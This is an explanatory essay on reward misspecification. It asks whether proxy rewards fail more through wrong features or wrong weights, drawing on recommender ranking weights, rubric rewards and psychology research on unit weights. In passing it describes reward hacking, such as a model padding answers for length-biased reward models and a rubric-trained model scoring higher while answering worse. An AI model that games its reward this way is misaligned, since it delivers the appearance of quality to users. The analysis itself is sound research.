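# Do misaligned rewards come more from the wrong features or from the wrong weights?

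## Features, weights and the ways a reward can be wrong

A reward function assigns a number to an outcome or a piece of behaviour. In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns by trial and error. The system acts, the reward function scores the result, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Over many thousands of rounds, this pushes the system towards whatever scores highly, including things its designers never had in mind. A social media feed that shows the top-scoring posts also delivers more of whatever scores well, though without the trial and error.

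The true reward is the score that would fully express what the designers want. Designers rarely have it in a form that a computer can evaluate, so they train on a proxy reward that they can compute. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) say in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that designers use a proxy because it is easier to measure or easier to optimise than the true reward. In their example, the engineers of a recommender system care about users' well-being but use click-through rates or watch time because well-being is hard to measure. Training may then raise the proxy reward in ways that lower the true reward, which researchers call reward hacking. The regret is the amount of true reward lost by optimising the proxy instead.

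Most proxy rewards combine several measured properties, or features. The commonest way to combine them is a weighted sum:

r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

Each f is a feature, and each w is its weight, which sets how much one unit of that feature counts in the total. The ratio of two weights is the exchange rate between their features. X (formerly Twitter) published the weights behind its feed in August 2026. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026), which summarises Business Insider's reading of the code, lists 0.5 points for a like, 1 for a repost, about 4 for a follow, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the post's link. Ten likes are therefore worth one reply, and forty are worth one copied link. The features here are a model's estimates of how likely the viewer is to like each post, reply to it and so on. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and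 Gao, 2026) distinguishes estimating the reactions, which is a forecasting task, from setting the weights, which express the platform's judgment of what each reaction is worth.

The running example is a simpler recommender from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). Its designer cares about four attributes of a feed: ad revenue, engagement quality (whether interactions are meaningful), diversity of content, and the well-being of the community. The true reward is the sum of the four, so each true weight is one. Ad revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity take effort and money to measure, and community well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designer includes ad revenue and engagement quality in the proxy and leaves out the other two. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited room, so past a certain point more of one attribute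 means less of another.

### Where the features and weights are

In a hand-written reward, an engineer picks the features and sets their weights, and anyone with the source code can read both. Pan and colleagues use a simulated road network in which an AI system drives some of the cars. The reward penalises long commutes, and it penalises hard acceleration because of carbon emissions. In their simulated epidemic, the system sets the level of social distancing, and the reward weighs infections against the severity of the restrictions.

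Nobody writes such a list for a learned reward model, which is a neural network that developers train on preferences. People, or another AI system, pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training adjusts the network until the preferred answer tends to get the higher score. The usual design takes a language model and replaces its final, word-predicting layer with a layer that outputs one number. The earlier layers turn the prompt and answer into many values, often thousands, and the last layer multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results. The score is still a weighted sum of features, but training sets the features and weights together, and the features have no names.

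Rubric rewards bring the names back. Their starting point is a written list of criteria, such as whether a medical answer tells the user to call an ambulance. A judge, normally another language model, checks the answer against each criterion separately. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) sets out the standard formula, in which each verdict s is 0 or 1, each criterion has a weight, and behaviour to avoid has a negative weight:

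r = (w₁s₁ + … + wₘsₘ) / (sum of the positive weights), held between 0 and 1

According to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the people who write the rubric may assign the weights, or developers may learn them from preference data, derive them from correlations among the criteria or adapt them during training.

Fan and colleagues also show that a criterion's effective weight can differ from its written weight. Many judges return a graded score instead of a yes or no, and the gap between the average score of answers that satisfy a criterion and that of answers that fail it varies from one criterion to the next. If that gap is Δ, a criterion with written weight w has an effective weight of w × Δ. With the open language model Mistral-7B as judge, the gap averaged about 22 points, with a standard deviation of about 9. Two criteria with equal written weights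 and gaps of 30 and 10 would differ threefold in influence. A weight is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the feature it multiplies, and this is also true of hand-written rewards.

### Kinds of fault

A feature error is a fault in what the reward measures. A weight error gives the right features the wrong relative importance. There are several kinds of feature error.

The simplest error is to leave a feature that matters out of the reward, as with community well-being in the recommender. Fixing an omission takes more than adjusting weights. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes an effort to make feeds reflect what users value, which first required a model that scores posts for expressions of basic human values, following a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Only then could users set weights on those values. In experiments with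 141 and 250 participants, people managed to build feeds that matched their values, and these feeds differed substantially from feeds ranked by engagement.

The opposite mistake is to include a spurious feature, one that correlates with good answers in the training data but is not itself wanted. Length is the familiar example in learned reward models. If the answers people prefer tend to be longer, the reward model can learn to reward length itself, and a system trained against it learns to pad its answers.

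A reward has a poor measure when its designers chose the right concept but measure it badly. For example, feeds that rank posts by engagement use it as a sign of interest. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which Ziv Epstein and colleagues surveyed 715 randomly chosen X users about their values and compared the answers with the posts in each user's feeds. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts that fitted them. People often respond to what angers them, so a count of replies does not distinguish interest from its opposite.

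A sound feature can also have restricted scope, meaning that it covers too little. Pan and colleagues give the example of a city that wants to keep traffic moving but monitors speeds only on highways because monitoring every road is too expensive. A controller can then improve the measured speed by pushing congestion onto local streets.

Sometimes a reward gives a feature a weight with the wrong sign. Facebook once gave the angry-face reaction five times the weight of a like, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*, which relays Washington Post reporting. Facebook cut the weight to four times a like in 2018 and eventually to zero. By 2019 its data scientists had found that posts drawing angry faces were more likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. If an angry face is evidence of harm, its weight should have been negative.

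In arithmetic, a sign is part of the weight, so this last fault would be a weight error. In research on equal weighting, however, the analyst decides whether more of a feature is good or bad when choosing it, and then sets every weight to plus or minus one. Here, too, direction is part of the choice of features, because the argument below relies on that research.

The remaining errors are weight errors proper, where the reward includes every relevant feature, measures each one well and gives it the right sign, but weights the features in the wrong proportions. A traffic reward has this error if its term for emissions, a penalty on acceleration, is too small. The effect of such errors on behaviour varies a great deal. X's 2023 code gave a reply 13.5 points, and the weights of August 2026 give it 5. When Li and Gao ran both sets of weights through their reconstruction of X's ranking, the order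 of posts hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.995, where 1 means identical order).

### The combination rule

Even when the features are right and the weights are defensible, a reward can combine the features in the wrong form. In a sum, a surplus on one feature can always make up for a shortfall on another. Designers sometimes want this, but it can also defeat the purpose. For example, if a medical answer should mention calling an ambulance and doesn't, adding advice on hydration does not make it acceptable.

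Alternatives to a weighted sum include products, which shrink towards zero when any one factor does, and gates, which give reward only if a condition holds. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a gate for rubrics. It computes the weighted sum, then replaces it with zero if the answer fails any essential criterion or only partly satisfies two or more of them. A large weight can partly imitate this. If one essential yes-or-no criterion outweighs all the others together, an answer that misses it cannot score above one that meets it. But the sum still rewards the other criteria, so a system that cannot yet meet the essential one will collect those rewards.

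*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes training a small language model on clinical questions with a weighted-sum rubric. The model's score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Grouping the rubric's criteria so that a group earned reward only when all its criteria were met recovered a third of that drop. The wording of the criteria did not change, so the recovered part is hard to attribute to a missing feature.

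Li and Gao make a similar comparison for the X feed, in a simulation calibrated on posts from the 2024 US election. They kept the predicted reactions and the weights, and added a gate that lowers a post's score when the model expects few replies or quotes. This moved simulated exposure away from low-credibility sources. They also tried 2,083 different sets of weights in the plain sum, without the gate. About three quarters of these moved exposure toward low-credibility sources. The best set achieved 74.6% of the gate's effect, but it put all the weight on quotes, which amounts to a different feed. The gate's own effect was modest. At a strict setting, it cut the low-credibility share of exposure by about 8%. The original fault can also be described as a missing feature. The score contains no feature for a source's credibility, and the gate partly compensates because the mix of reactions happens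 to carry some information about it.

### Is an omitted feature just a weight of zero?

The distinction between features and weights has a more general weakness. Any omission becomes a weight error if the list of features is long enough to include what was left out. The recommender's proxy is ad revenue plus engagement quality, but it can equally be written as a sum of all four attributes with weights of 1, 1, 0 and 0. Similarly, Facebook's score with a weight of zero on the angry face ranks posts exactly as it would if the angry face were not on the list. If the two kinds of fault differ only in notation, the answer to which causes more harm seems to depend only on how the reward is written.

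Two practical differences remain. One is whether more data could correct the fault without changing the set of features. Suppose the designers collect thousands of judgments of whole feeds and fit the weights to them. If community well-being is on the list of features, its estimated weight will move away from zero as the judgments come in. If the list contains only ad revenue and engagement quality, more data will make those two weights more precise but will never add a third. The fitted weights may absorb some of the missing feature's influence if it is correlated with the listed ones, but this helps only as long as the correlation holds.

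A reviewer reading the reward is also more likely to notice a zero weight than a missing feature. The line "community well-being: 0" may prompt them to ask why the weight is zero, but if the line is missing, they have to think of community well-being themselves.

How far inspection favours weights depends on the system, though. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the feed through some 615,000 lines of the code that X released in 2025. They sorted its components by how much an outsider can check, and in one class the logic was visible but the numbers were not. For instance, the code multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by a factor that defaults to 0.75, but the live system can override that value. They also found 13 places where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting missing from the release. A reviewer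 of that code could notice a missing feature more easily than learn the weight of a listed one. Learned reward models have the opposite problem, because anyone who holds the model can print the weights in its last layer, but those weights multiply features that nobody has named.

A reward that gives community well-being a weight of zero will produce the same feed as a reward that leaves it out, so the two do the same harm when used. The faults differ in how likely they are to last and in who can fix them.

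### The argument in premises

Since the 1970s psychologists, Robyn Dawes prominent among them, have studied how well simple formulas predict outcomes such as a student's grades. Their results suggest an answer to the question of where misaligned rewards come from. Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. Given the right cues (the psychologists' word for features), crude weights do nearly as well as weights fitted to data.
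2. Reward functions resemble the composites in those studies: they too add up several features, each with a weight.
3. People do not reliably choose the right features.

Therefore most of the risk in a misaligned reward sits in its features.

The conclusion does not follow from the first premise alone. The studies behind that premise held the cues fixed and varied the weights, so they can show that changing the weights does little harm when the cues are good. They did not swap good cues for bad ones, so they don't measure how much harm a bad cue does or how often designers pick one. The argument relies on the third premise for that frequency, and that premise needs its own evidence.

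The second premise is open to doubt for other reasons too. A reward with a gate is not a weighted sum, so findings about weighted sums may not apply to it. Even a reward that is a weighted sum is used differently from a predictive formula. Predicting students' grades with a formula does not change the students, whereas training against a reward changes the behaviour that the reward scores. An error too small to matter in a forecast might grow once a system starts searching for behaviour that exploits it.

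The conclusion is also about risk, which can be measured for each kind of fault by its expected regret, the probability of the fault times the average regret it causes. In a made-up example, if nine rewards in ten have poor weights and lose 2% of the true reward as a result, the expected loss is 1.8%. If three in ten lack an important feature and lose 20%, the expected loss is 6%, so features are the bigger worry even though feature errors are rarer. But if poor weights lose 10% instead of 2%, their expected loss is 9%, and weights become the bigger worry even though both errors are as frequent as before.

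The two parts of the argument need different kinds of evidence. Pan and colleagues built nine faulty rewards on purpose, so their experiments can show how much harm a fault does but not how common it is. Measuring how common faults are would take a survey of the rewards engineers actually write, which would not show the harm. Weight errors are probably almost universal, because nobody knows the exact right weights outside a stylised example like the recommender, where all four true weights are one. The argument still holds if they are, as long as those errors do little harm when the reward is optimised.

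## Why crude weights predict about as well as fitted ones

The first premise grew out of a dispute among psychologists over whether clinicians or formulas make better predictions. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed roughly 20 studies that compared trained clinicians with statistical formulas on tasks such as predicting how patients would respond to treatment. The formulas won or tied in all of them, as Dawes (1972) recounts in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*. Both sides had the same recorded information, and the researchers scored each by the correlation between its predictions and what happened. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means none. More than ten years later Meehl knew of only one study that clinicians had won, and Lewis Goldberg disputed that one.

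*The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) connects Dawes's interest in this research with a man on a locked ward who believed he was growing breasts. Psychiatrists spent six weeks looking for the cause of his supposed delusion before someone asked him to take off his shirt. He had a genetic condition and was in fact growing breasts.

Most of the formulas in Meehl's review used weights fitted to past cases. The standard method is multiple regression, which finds the weights that bring the weighted sum closest to the known outcomes of those cases. Dawes wanted to know how much of the formulas' success depended on the fitting.

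### Random weights and unit weights

In 1974 Dawes and Bernard Corrigan took data from five earlier comparisons and replaced the fitted weights with random ones. Dawes (1979) describes the method and results in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. They first standardised every cue by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that all the cues had the same spread. They oriented each cue so that higher values should predict more of the outcome. Then they drew each weight at random from a normal distribution, ignoring the sign of the draw, and built 10,000 formulas this way for each comparison. They also tried unit weights, which add up the standardised cues.

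In one comparison, 80 graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted the first-year grades of 90 others from ten cues, including aptitude scores, college grades and peer ratings. The average judge's predictions correlated .33 with the actual grades, compared with .51 for random weights and .60 for unit weights. The correlation for regression weights was .69 on the students used to fit them, but .57 under cross-validation, which fits the weights on some cases and tests them on others.

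| What the judges predicted | Judges | Model of the judge | Random weights | Unit weights | Regression, cross-validated | Regression, same sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 | .46 |
| Grades (Illinois judges) | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Grades (Oregon judges) | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Faculty ratings of students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 | .54 |
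| Values assigned to ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | – | .97 |

The "model of the judge" is a formula whose weights come from a regression on the judge's own predictions. These models beat the judges they imitated, and in 1971 Dawes suggested that this was because a model keeps an expert's sound principles and drops the effects of boredom and headaches. Random weights did about as well or better in four of the five rows, and Dawes later wrote that his explanation was wrong.

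Some results in the table are weaker evidence than they appear. Unit weights had to beat the average random formula, because a unit-weighted score is in effect the average of all the random formulas' scores, and averaging cancels some of their separate errors. The two rows on grades cover the same 90 students, so they are one test of the weights with two sets of judges. The faculty ratings covered 111 students, with about half of them left for scoring. In a sample that small, chance alone can easily move a correlation by .1, which is unit weights' entire lead over regression there.

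The first row goes against the premise. Squaring the correlations shows that regression explained 21% of the variance in the diagnoses, while unit weights explained 12%. That comparison had 861 patients and 11 cues, or nearly 80 cases per cue, while the comparison of grades had nine cases per cue.

Unit weights also work in settings where people wouldn't normally run a regression. Dawes describes a study of 42 couples in which one partner recorded how often they had sex and how often they argued. Subtracting arguments from sex, which gives the counts weights of minus one and plus one, produced a negative score for only two of the 30 happily married couples and for all 12 unhappy ones. In a group of 27 people in Oregon, the difference correlated .40 with their rated happiness, although neither count was a significant predictor alone.

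### The flat maximum

Two sets of weights can look very different and still produce similar scores. For example, suppose X and Y are standardised and uncorrelated, and compare the composites X + 2Y and 2X + Y. Y's weight relative to X's is four times as large in the first as in the second. Yet their covariance is 1×2 + 2×1 = 4 and each has a variance of 1² + 2² = 5, so their correlation is 4/5, or .80. The equal-weight composite X + Y correlates .95 with each.

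Rozeboom (1979), in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, gives a general version of this calculation. It depends on how uneven the true weights are, which he measures by v, their standard deviation divided by their mean. For uncorrelated cues on a common scale, the squared correlation between the truly weighted composite and the equally weighted one is

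r² = 1 / (1 + v²)

If the true weights are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, v² is one third, so r² is .75 and r is .87. Most cues in real data are correlated, though. Suppose there are k cues and every pair correlates by the same amount, ρ. Rozeboom's result then becomes

r² = 1 / (1 + v²d), where d = (1 − ρ) / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With four cues that correlate .5 with one another, d is .2 and r² rises from .75 to .94. With ten such cues, r² is .97. Every composite of correlated cues accumulates what the cues share, while the parts that differ from cue to cue partly cancel. As the number of cues grows, r² approaches 1. The statistician Samuel Wilks proved in 1938 that, given enough positively correlated cues, practically any two sets of positive weights lead to the same predictions.

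*In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter*, a 1998 article on Wilks's theorem, argues that the rank order of candidates stays almost constant whatever the weights. This requires the composite scores produced by different weights to correlate very close to 1. If scores are roughly normally distributed, two composites that correlate .80 rank two randomly chosen candidates in opposite orders about one time in five. Even at .95, this happens about one time in ten.

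The worst case for equal weights is an outcome that depends on one cue alone, with every other true weight at zero. Then v² equals k − 1, and the formula simplifies to

r² = (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth worked out this minimum in 1975. For four cues with ρ = .5, the minimum squared correlation is 2.5/4, or .625, so the correlation cannot fall below .79 as long as no weight has the wrong sign. With uncorrelated cues the minimum correlation is much lower, at .50 for four cues and .32 for ten. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, gives a short proof of a looser bound that does not require equal correlations. The equally weighted composite correlates with any other composite whose weights are all positive at least as highly as the smallest row average in the table of correlations among the cues. For four cues with ρ = .5, this bound is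 .625, while the exact minimum is .79.

This insensitivity is usually called the flat maximum, a term Dawes takes from Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards. The loss in accuracy grows with the square of the error in a weight, so a graph of accuracy against the weight has a flat top. In an example from Dawes's 1972 bulletin, a single cue correlates .71 with the outcome. The best weight is also .71, and it leaves about 50% of the variance unexplained. A weight of .41 or 1.01 is off by .3, which adds .3², or 9 percentage points, to the unexplained variance, while an error of .1 would add 1 point.

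Rozeboom warns against applying the simple trend without looking at how the cues are arranged. For example, a score for the recommender might combine 20 cues, of which ten are near-copies measuring engagement and ten are near-copies measuring community well-being, which is unrelated to engagement. The average correlation among the cues is about .47. If the true weights are three for each engagement cue and one for each well-being cue, putting that average into the formula suggests that equal weights should correlate .99 with the truth, so the weights would hardly matter. The actual figure is .89, because the 20 cues behave like two and the true weights differ only between those two groups.

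### Wainer's theorem and its mistakes

The best-known statement of the result is a theorem in Wainer (1976), *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models: It Don't Make No Nevermind*. The theorem covers k uncorrelated cues and an outcome, all standardised, with true weights spread evenly between .25 and .75. According to the theorem, an analyst who uses .5 for every weight should expect to lose less than k/96 of the outcome's variance. Wainer concluded that unequal weights are very rarely needed when prediction is the only aim.

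Under the squared loss just described, an error of γ in one weight loses γ² of the variance, and these losses add up when the cues are uncorrelated. The proof then averages γ² over the interval. Wainer integrates γ² from 0 to .25, doubles the result to cover errors in both directions, and gets 1/96 per cue, but doesn't divide by the interval's width, .5. Dividing gives the correct figure of 1/48, which is also the variance of a uniform distribution between .25 and .75. Wainer's warm-up example has the same mistake. The true weight is .9, the analyst uses anything from .8 to 1, and the printed expected loss of .00067 should be .0033. Rozeboom credits J. E. Laughlin with correcting the theorem in 1978.

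Doubling the loss weakens Wainer's argument only a little. Rozeboom's own objection is more serious, because he shows that the theorem's conditions can hold for at most three cues. When cues are uncorrelated, their squared weights sum to the share of variance they explain, which cannot exceed 1. Under Wainer's assumptions the average squared weight is .5² + 1/48, or about .27, so three cues explain 81% of the variance and four would have to explain 108%.

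With three cues, equal weights lose 3/48 of the variance, so the explained share drops from about 81% to 75%. The loss is one thirteenth of what the true weights explain, but it raises the unexplained share by a third, from 19% to 25%. Hand reports a similar contrast in a comparison of classifiers. On one data set, a simple linear method achieved 91% of the possible improvement over guessing the most common class, yet it made nearly six times as many errors as the best method. When predictions are already very accurate, a small loss in explained variance can be a large part of the remaining error.

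Wainer's weights are also rather even, with a v² of only 1/12. Rozeboom thought it unreasonable to expect a v² much below .1 or .2 in real regressions. With uncorrelated cues, those values mean a loss of 9% and 17% of the explained variance. If the weights are spread evenly down to zero, the loss is 25%.

### Estimation noise

The comparison so far has been with the true weights, but an analyst has only estimates from a sample, and these contain noise. Psychologists had complained about this long before Dawes. de Rooij, Pratiwi and colleagues (2019), in *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature*, quote J. P. Guilford's 1936 verdict that "weighting is not worth the trouble". In 1951 Edward Cureton explained that regression predicts new cases less well than expected because it fits the errors in the sample as well as the trends. He expected equal weights to do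 better in a second sample. Equal weights are biased, since the true weights are not equal, but they do not change from one sample to the next.

Unit weights can therefore do well for two reasons. They lose little accuracy even compared with the true weights, and estimated weights lose some accuracy to noise. Only the second reason disappears as data accumulate. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) write in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* that equal weights can outperform estimated weights when the error in estimating the weights is larger than the true differences in importance.

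Dawes's rule of thumb is that regression weights need 15 or 20 observations per predictor before they beat unit weights on new cases. He also cites analytical work by Einhorn and Hogarth and by V. Srinivasan, in which the number needed depends on how predictable the outcome is and how the predictors are correlated. For uncorrelated predictors, a short calculation gives the critical sample size, at which the two methods predict equally well.

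Let R² be the share of variance that the true weights explain. Estimating k weights from n cases adds an error of about k(1 − R²)/n. The equal-weights method estimates a single multiplier for the summed cues, so its noise is only (1 − R²)/n. But it also has a fixed cost from ignoring the real differences between the weights. By Rozeboom's formula that cost is R² × v²/(1 + v²), and no amount of data reduces it. Setting the two totals equal gives

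n* = (k − 1) × (1 − R²)/R² × (1 + v²)/v²

The ratio of cases to cues that regression needs varies with the problem. Suppose there are ten cues, the true weights are spread evenly from zero upwards, and the outcome is hard to predict, with an R² of .2. The critical sample size is then 9 × 4 × 4 = 144, or about 14 cases per cue, which is close to Dawes's rule. It falls to 36 if R² is .5, and rises to 891, or nearly 90 per cue, if R² is .1 and the true weights are more alike, with a v² of .1. Positive correlations among the cues raise it further, because they reduce the loss of accuracy from equal weights, which doesn't depend on sample size.

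The calculation also helps with an old disagreement. Einhorn and Hogarth did not recommend equal weights when a large sample shows that the true weights differ. Wainer replied that sample size was irrelevant because his theorem already assumed perfect knowledge of the weights. Regression does predict better above the critical sample size, as Einhorn and Hogarth held, but Wainer was right that the advantage may still be small. Its size depends on v² and the correlations among the cues, and it was not small for the 861 psychiatric patients. de Rooij and colleagues describe a harsher dispute between Wainer, who recommended equal weights in almost any circumstances, and Pruzek and Frederick, who found them useful in very few.

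Analysts can also combine equal and fitted weights. De Rooij and colleagues rewrite the regression to include the sum of all the cues and a term for each cue's departure from the average, then penalise the departures. The weights stay nearly equal when there is little data and move apart when there is more. This kind of shrinkage reduced prediction error in an example that predicts symptoms from nine scales of an emotion questionnaire. It treats an unproven cue as no less important than the others, whereas most modern methods shrink weights towards zero and so treat such a cue as useless.

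A large sample removes noise only for the setting it came from. Lin and colleagues prove a result about curved relationships, and the same algebra works for weights. Suppose regression on unlimited data gives one cue a weight .2 above the average and another a weight .2 below it. If the true differences from the average have shrunk to .1 in a new setting, fitted and equal weights do equally well there, since each is off by .1 on both cues. If the differences have shrunk further, equal weights do better. Using 92,258 bank loans made between 1993 and 1997, Hand shows that the error rate of a fixed rule rose as the population of borrowers changed. Lin and colleagues caution that the research on equal weights does not by itself show that simple linear formulas do better in new settings.

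Sometimes there is no outcome data to fit weights to. Dawes imagines an admissions committee that really wants to predict "professional self-actualization", which it cannot define precisely and could not observe for another 20 years. The committee can still name cues that should go with it and add them up. Reward designers are often in the same position, because they have no computable true reward to run a regression on. They can't justify equal weights by pointing to noise in fitted ones, so they have to rely on the other reason, that equal weights would do almost as well as the true ones.

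### Later tests on many data sets

In *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions*, Dana and Dawes (2004) drew small samples from large real and synthetic data sets, derived weights from each sample by several methods, and tested how well those weights predicted outcomes in the full set. They concluded that social scientists should avoid regression weights for prediction unless they expect extremely small errors or have more than 100 observations per predictor, which is a much stronger rule than the one from 1979.

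In *Notes on "The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression"* (2018), a statistician accepts the paper's advice for small, noisy samples but objects to applying it more broadly. The statistician criticizes the paper for not presenting its result as an ordinary trade-off between bias and noise, and also points out that the full data sets used for scoring contained the samples used for fitting, and that unit weights hardly use the data at all, since experts had supplied the signs.

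Nelson (2018), in *Simpler Isn't Better*, reran part of the simulations with parameters restricted to values plausible in social science. Equal weights could then perform quite differently than originally reported. Nelson recommends keeping ordinary regression except in the very rare case where researchers know a lot in advance about how the parameters are related. There is reason to expect such reversals, because a simulation's result depends heavily on the weights its author builds in. Raising v² from .1 to .33, for example, cuts the critical sample size by almost two thirds.

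*Simple Regression Models* (2017) compared simple formulas with state-of-the-art regression methods on 60 real data sets. Simple formulas such as equal weights routinely predicted better, especially when the training sets were small. No single simple formula did well on every data set, but nearly every data set had at least one that did. This weakens the support for crude weights, because someone who has to pick a formula in advance does not know which one will do well.

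Forecasting US presidential elections is an almost ideal case for equal weights because there are so few elections to learn from. *Improving forecasts using equally weighted predictors* replaced the regression weights in nine published models with equal weights. Over the ten elections from 1976 to 2012, this lowered the errors of six of the nine models, and the average error fell by a modest 5%.

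These tests support premise 1 for small and noisy samples. With plenty of data, regression usually predicts at least as well as unit weights and can do much better, as it did with the psychiatric patients. Unit weights are often still useful then, but it is no longer safe to assume that they predict nearly as well as regression.

### When the result holds

All of this work assumes that every cue's weight has the correct sign. Dawes and Corrigan's random weights varied only in size, not in sign. If one of four uncorrelated, equally important cues has its sign reversed, the resulting composite correlates .50 with the correct one, the same as if three cues were dropped and only one kept, with its correct sign. Wainer advised analysts to leave out any cue whose direction they did not know.

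The cues must also be on a common scale. Dawes compares an applicant who has a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3 with one who has 680 and 3.7. Adding the raw numbers gives 753.3 and 683.7, and the grades have almost no influence. Suppose the average applicant has 700 and 3.5, with standard deviations of 50 and .2. After standardising, the first applicant scores +1 and −1, for a total of 0. The second scores −.4 and +1, for a total of .6, so the second now ranks higher.

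Equal weights on raw features are therefore not unit weights in this sense, and neither are equal written weights on the criteria in a rubric. Equal weights on standardised features are unit weights only for the population used to calculate the averages and standard deviations.

Each cue should also have a conditionally monotone effect, which means that more of it predicts more of the outcome whatever the values of the other cues. The relationship need not be linear. In the study of ellipses, the experimenters calculated the values by multiplying the dimensions in pairs and adding the products, and predictions made with unit weights still correlated .97 with those values. A cue that is best at a middle value fails the condition, but an analyst can recode it as the distance from that value.

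Gates satisfy the condition too, since meeting one more requirement never lowers the score. Dawes nevertheless treats the gate as the hardest case for a weighted sum. If two cues are the axes of a graph and the outcome is good only where both are high, the boundary of the good region is a right angle. When the cues contain measurement error, the best boundary based on them is curved, and with more error it approaches a straight line, which is the kind of boundary a weighted sum produces. Weighted sums did well in psychology partly because psychological measurements are noisy. Where a program can check exactly whether a requirement is met, the boundary keeps its right angle and a weighted sum fits it poorly.

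The result no longer holds when the cues have strong negative correlations. If X and Y have a correlation of ρ, the correlation between X + 2Y and 2X + Y is (4 + 5ρ)/(5 + 4ρ). This is .93 at ρ = .5, .80 at ρ = 0 and .50 at ρ = −.5. At ρ = −.8 it is zero, so the two sets of weights produce uncorrelated scores even though all their signs agree. *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions* examines such correlations when people choose among options.

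### Missing cues and the flat maximum

Dawes concluded that the important problem is finding the right variables, since weighting them optimally matters so little. The mathematics supports that conclusion less than it seems to, because omitting a cue is the same as giving it a weight of zero. The flat maximum therefore limits the loss from omissions as well as from poor weights. Suppose four cues each correlate .5 with the outcome and .5 with one another. Under Hand's formula for this arrangement, the four together explain 40% of the variance. Any three explain 37.5%, because they already carry most of the information the fourth would add.

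Leaving out a cue hurts prediction substantially when no other cue on the list correlates with it. If the same four cues were uncorrelated, they would explain all the variance in the outcome, and dropping one would lose a quarter of it. Equal weighting also loses a quarter of the explained variance when cues are uncorrelated and their true weights are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. So leaving out a cue does not necessarily hurt prediction more than weighting the cues badly.

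## Whether people pick the right features

Dawes's work supplies the argument's first premise, but he rejected the third. He held that people are good at choosing the variables that matter and at coding them, which means recording each one so that a higher value points clearly towards or away from the outcome. He thought people were bad at combining the variables into one judgment. He compared experts to chess grandmasters, who consider no more moves than weaker players do but know which ones to look at. If he is right, feature errors should be rare wherever experts design the reward, and the argument fails.

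Dawes's main example is a study of Hodgkin's disease that Einhorn published in 1972. Expert doctors coded the biopsies of 193 patients on several variables and then rated the overall severity of the disease. All the patients died, so Einhorn could compare the ratings with how long each had lived. The correlations were virtually zero, and some ran in the wrong direction. But the variables the doctors had coded did predict survival when Einhorn used them in a regression. Dawes also describes a 1976 study by Libby in which 43 loan officers asked for five financial ratios and used them to judge which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt. They classified 74% of the firms correctly on average, so the ratios they had asked for were informative.

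Both studies show that experts can name informative variables, but neither measures what the experts left out, because an incomplete list can still predict survival or bankruptcy. The Hodgkin's study is also a weak example of experts choosing variables well and combining them badly. If the doctors had only weighted the variables badly, the flat maximum suggests that their ratings would still have correlated somewhat with survival. A correlation near zero suggests that they misjudged the relevance or direction of some variables, which counts here as a feature error. Another possible explanation is that the doctors rated severity, which may not be the same as time to death.

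### What people leave off their own lists

Decision analysts call each thing a person wants from a decision an objective, and in a score each objective would become a feature. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) tested whether people can list their own objectives. Business students wrote down every objective that mattered to them in a decision. They then saw a master list of about 30 objectives, ticked the relevant ones, and marked which of those matched something they had already written. The ticked objectives without a match were ones they recognised as their own but had left out.

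| | Choosing a business school (full-time students) | Choosing a business school (executives) | Choosing a summer internship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Objectives ticked | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Already on their own list | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Left out at first | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Share left out | 56% | 54% | 53% |

Lack of time does not explain the omissions. The students choosing internships were making that decision at the time, had a week to think about it, and were encouraged to consult other people.

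People also omitted objectives they considered important. The executives ranked their ten most important objectives a week after making their lists, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had written. Of these executives, 35% had left out the objective they ranked first, and 79% had left out at least one of their top five. The internship students rated importance from 1 to 9, and gave an average of 7.4 to objectives they had listed and 6.8 to those they had omitted. For comparison, an objective that only five students had ticked averaged 4.7, and one that the researchers had made up averaged 2.9.

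Overlap between objectives is a bigger problem in interpreting these results. The internship list includes "enhances my resume", being at a respected company, and becoming more attractive for full-time jobs, so a student who wrote down one of these had partly covered the others. Bond and colleagues did not separate ends from means, and they acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that incomplete lists lead to worse decisions. But they also thought that participants had matched their objectives to the master list generously, which would make their own lists look more complete than they were.

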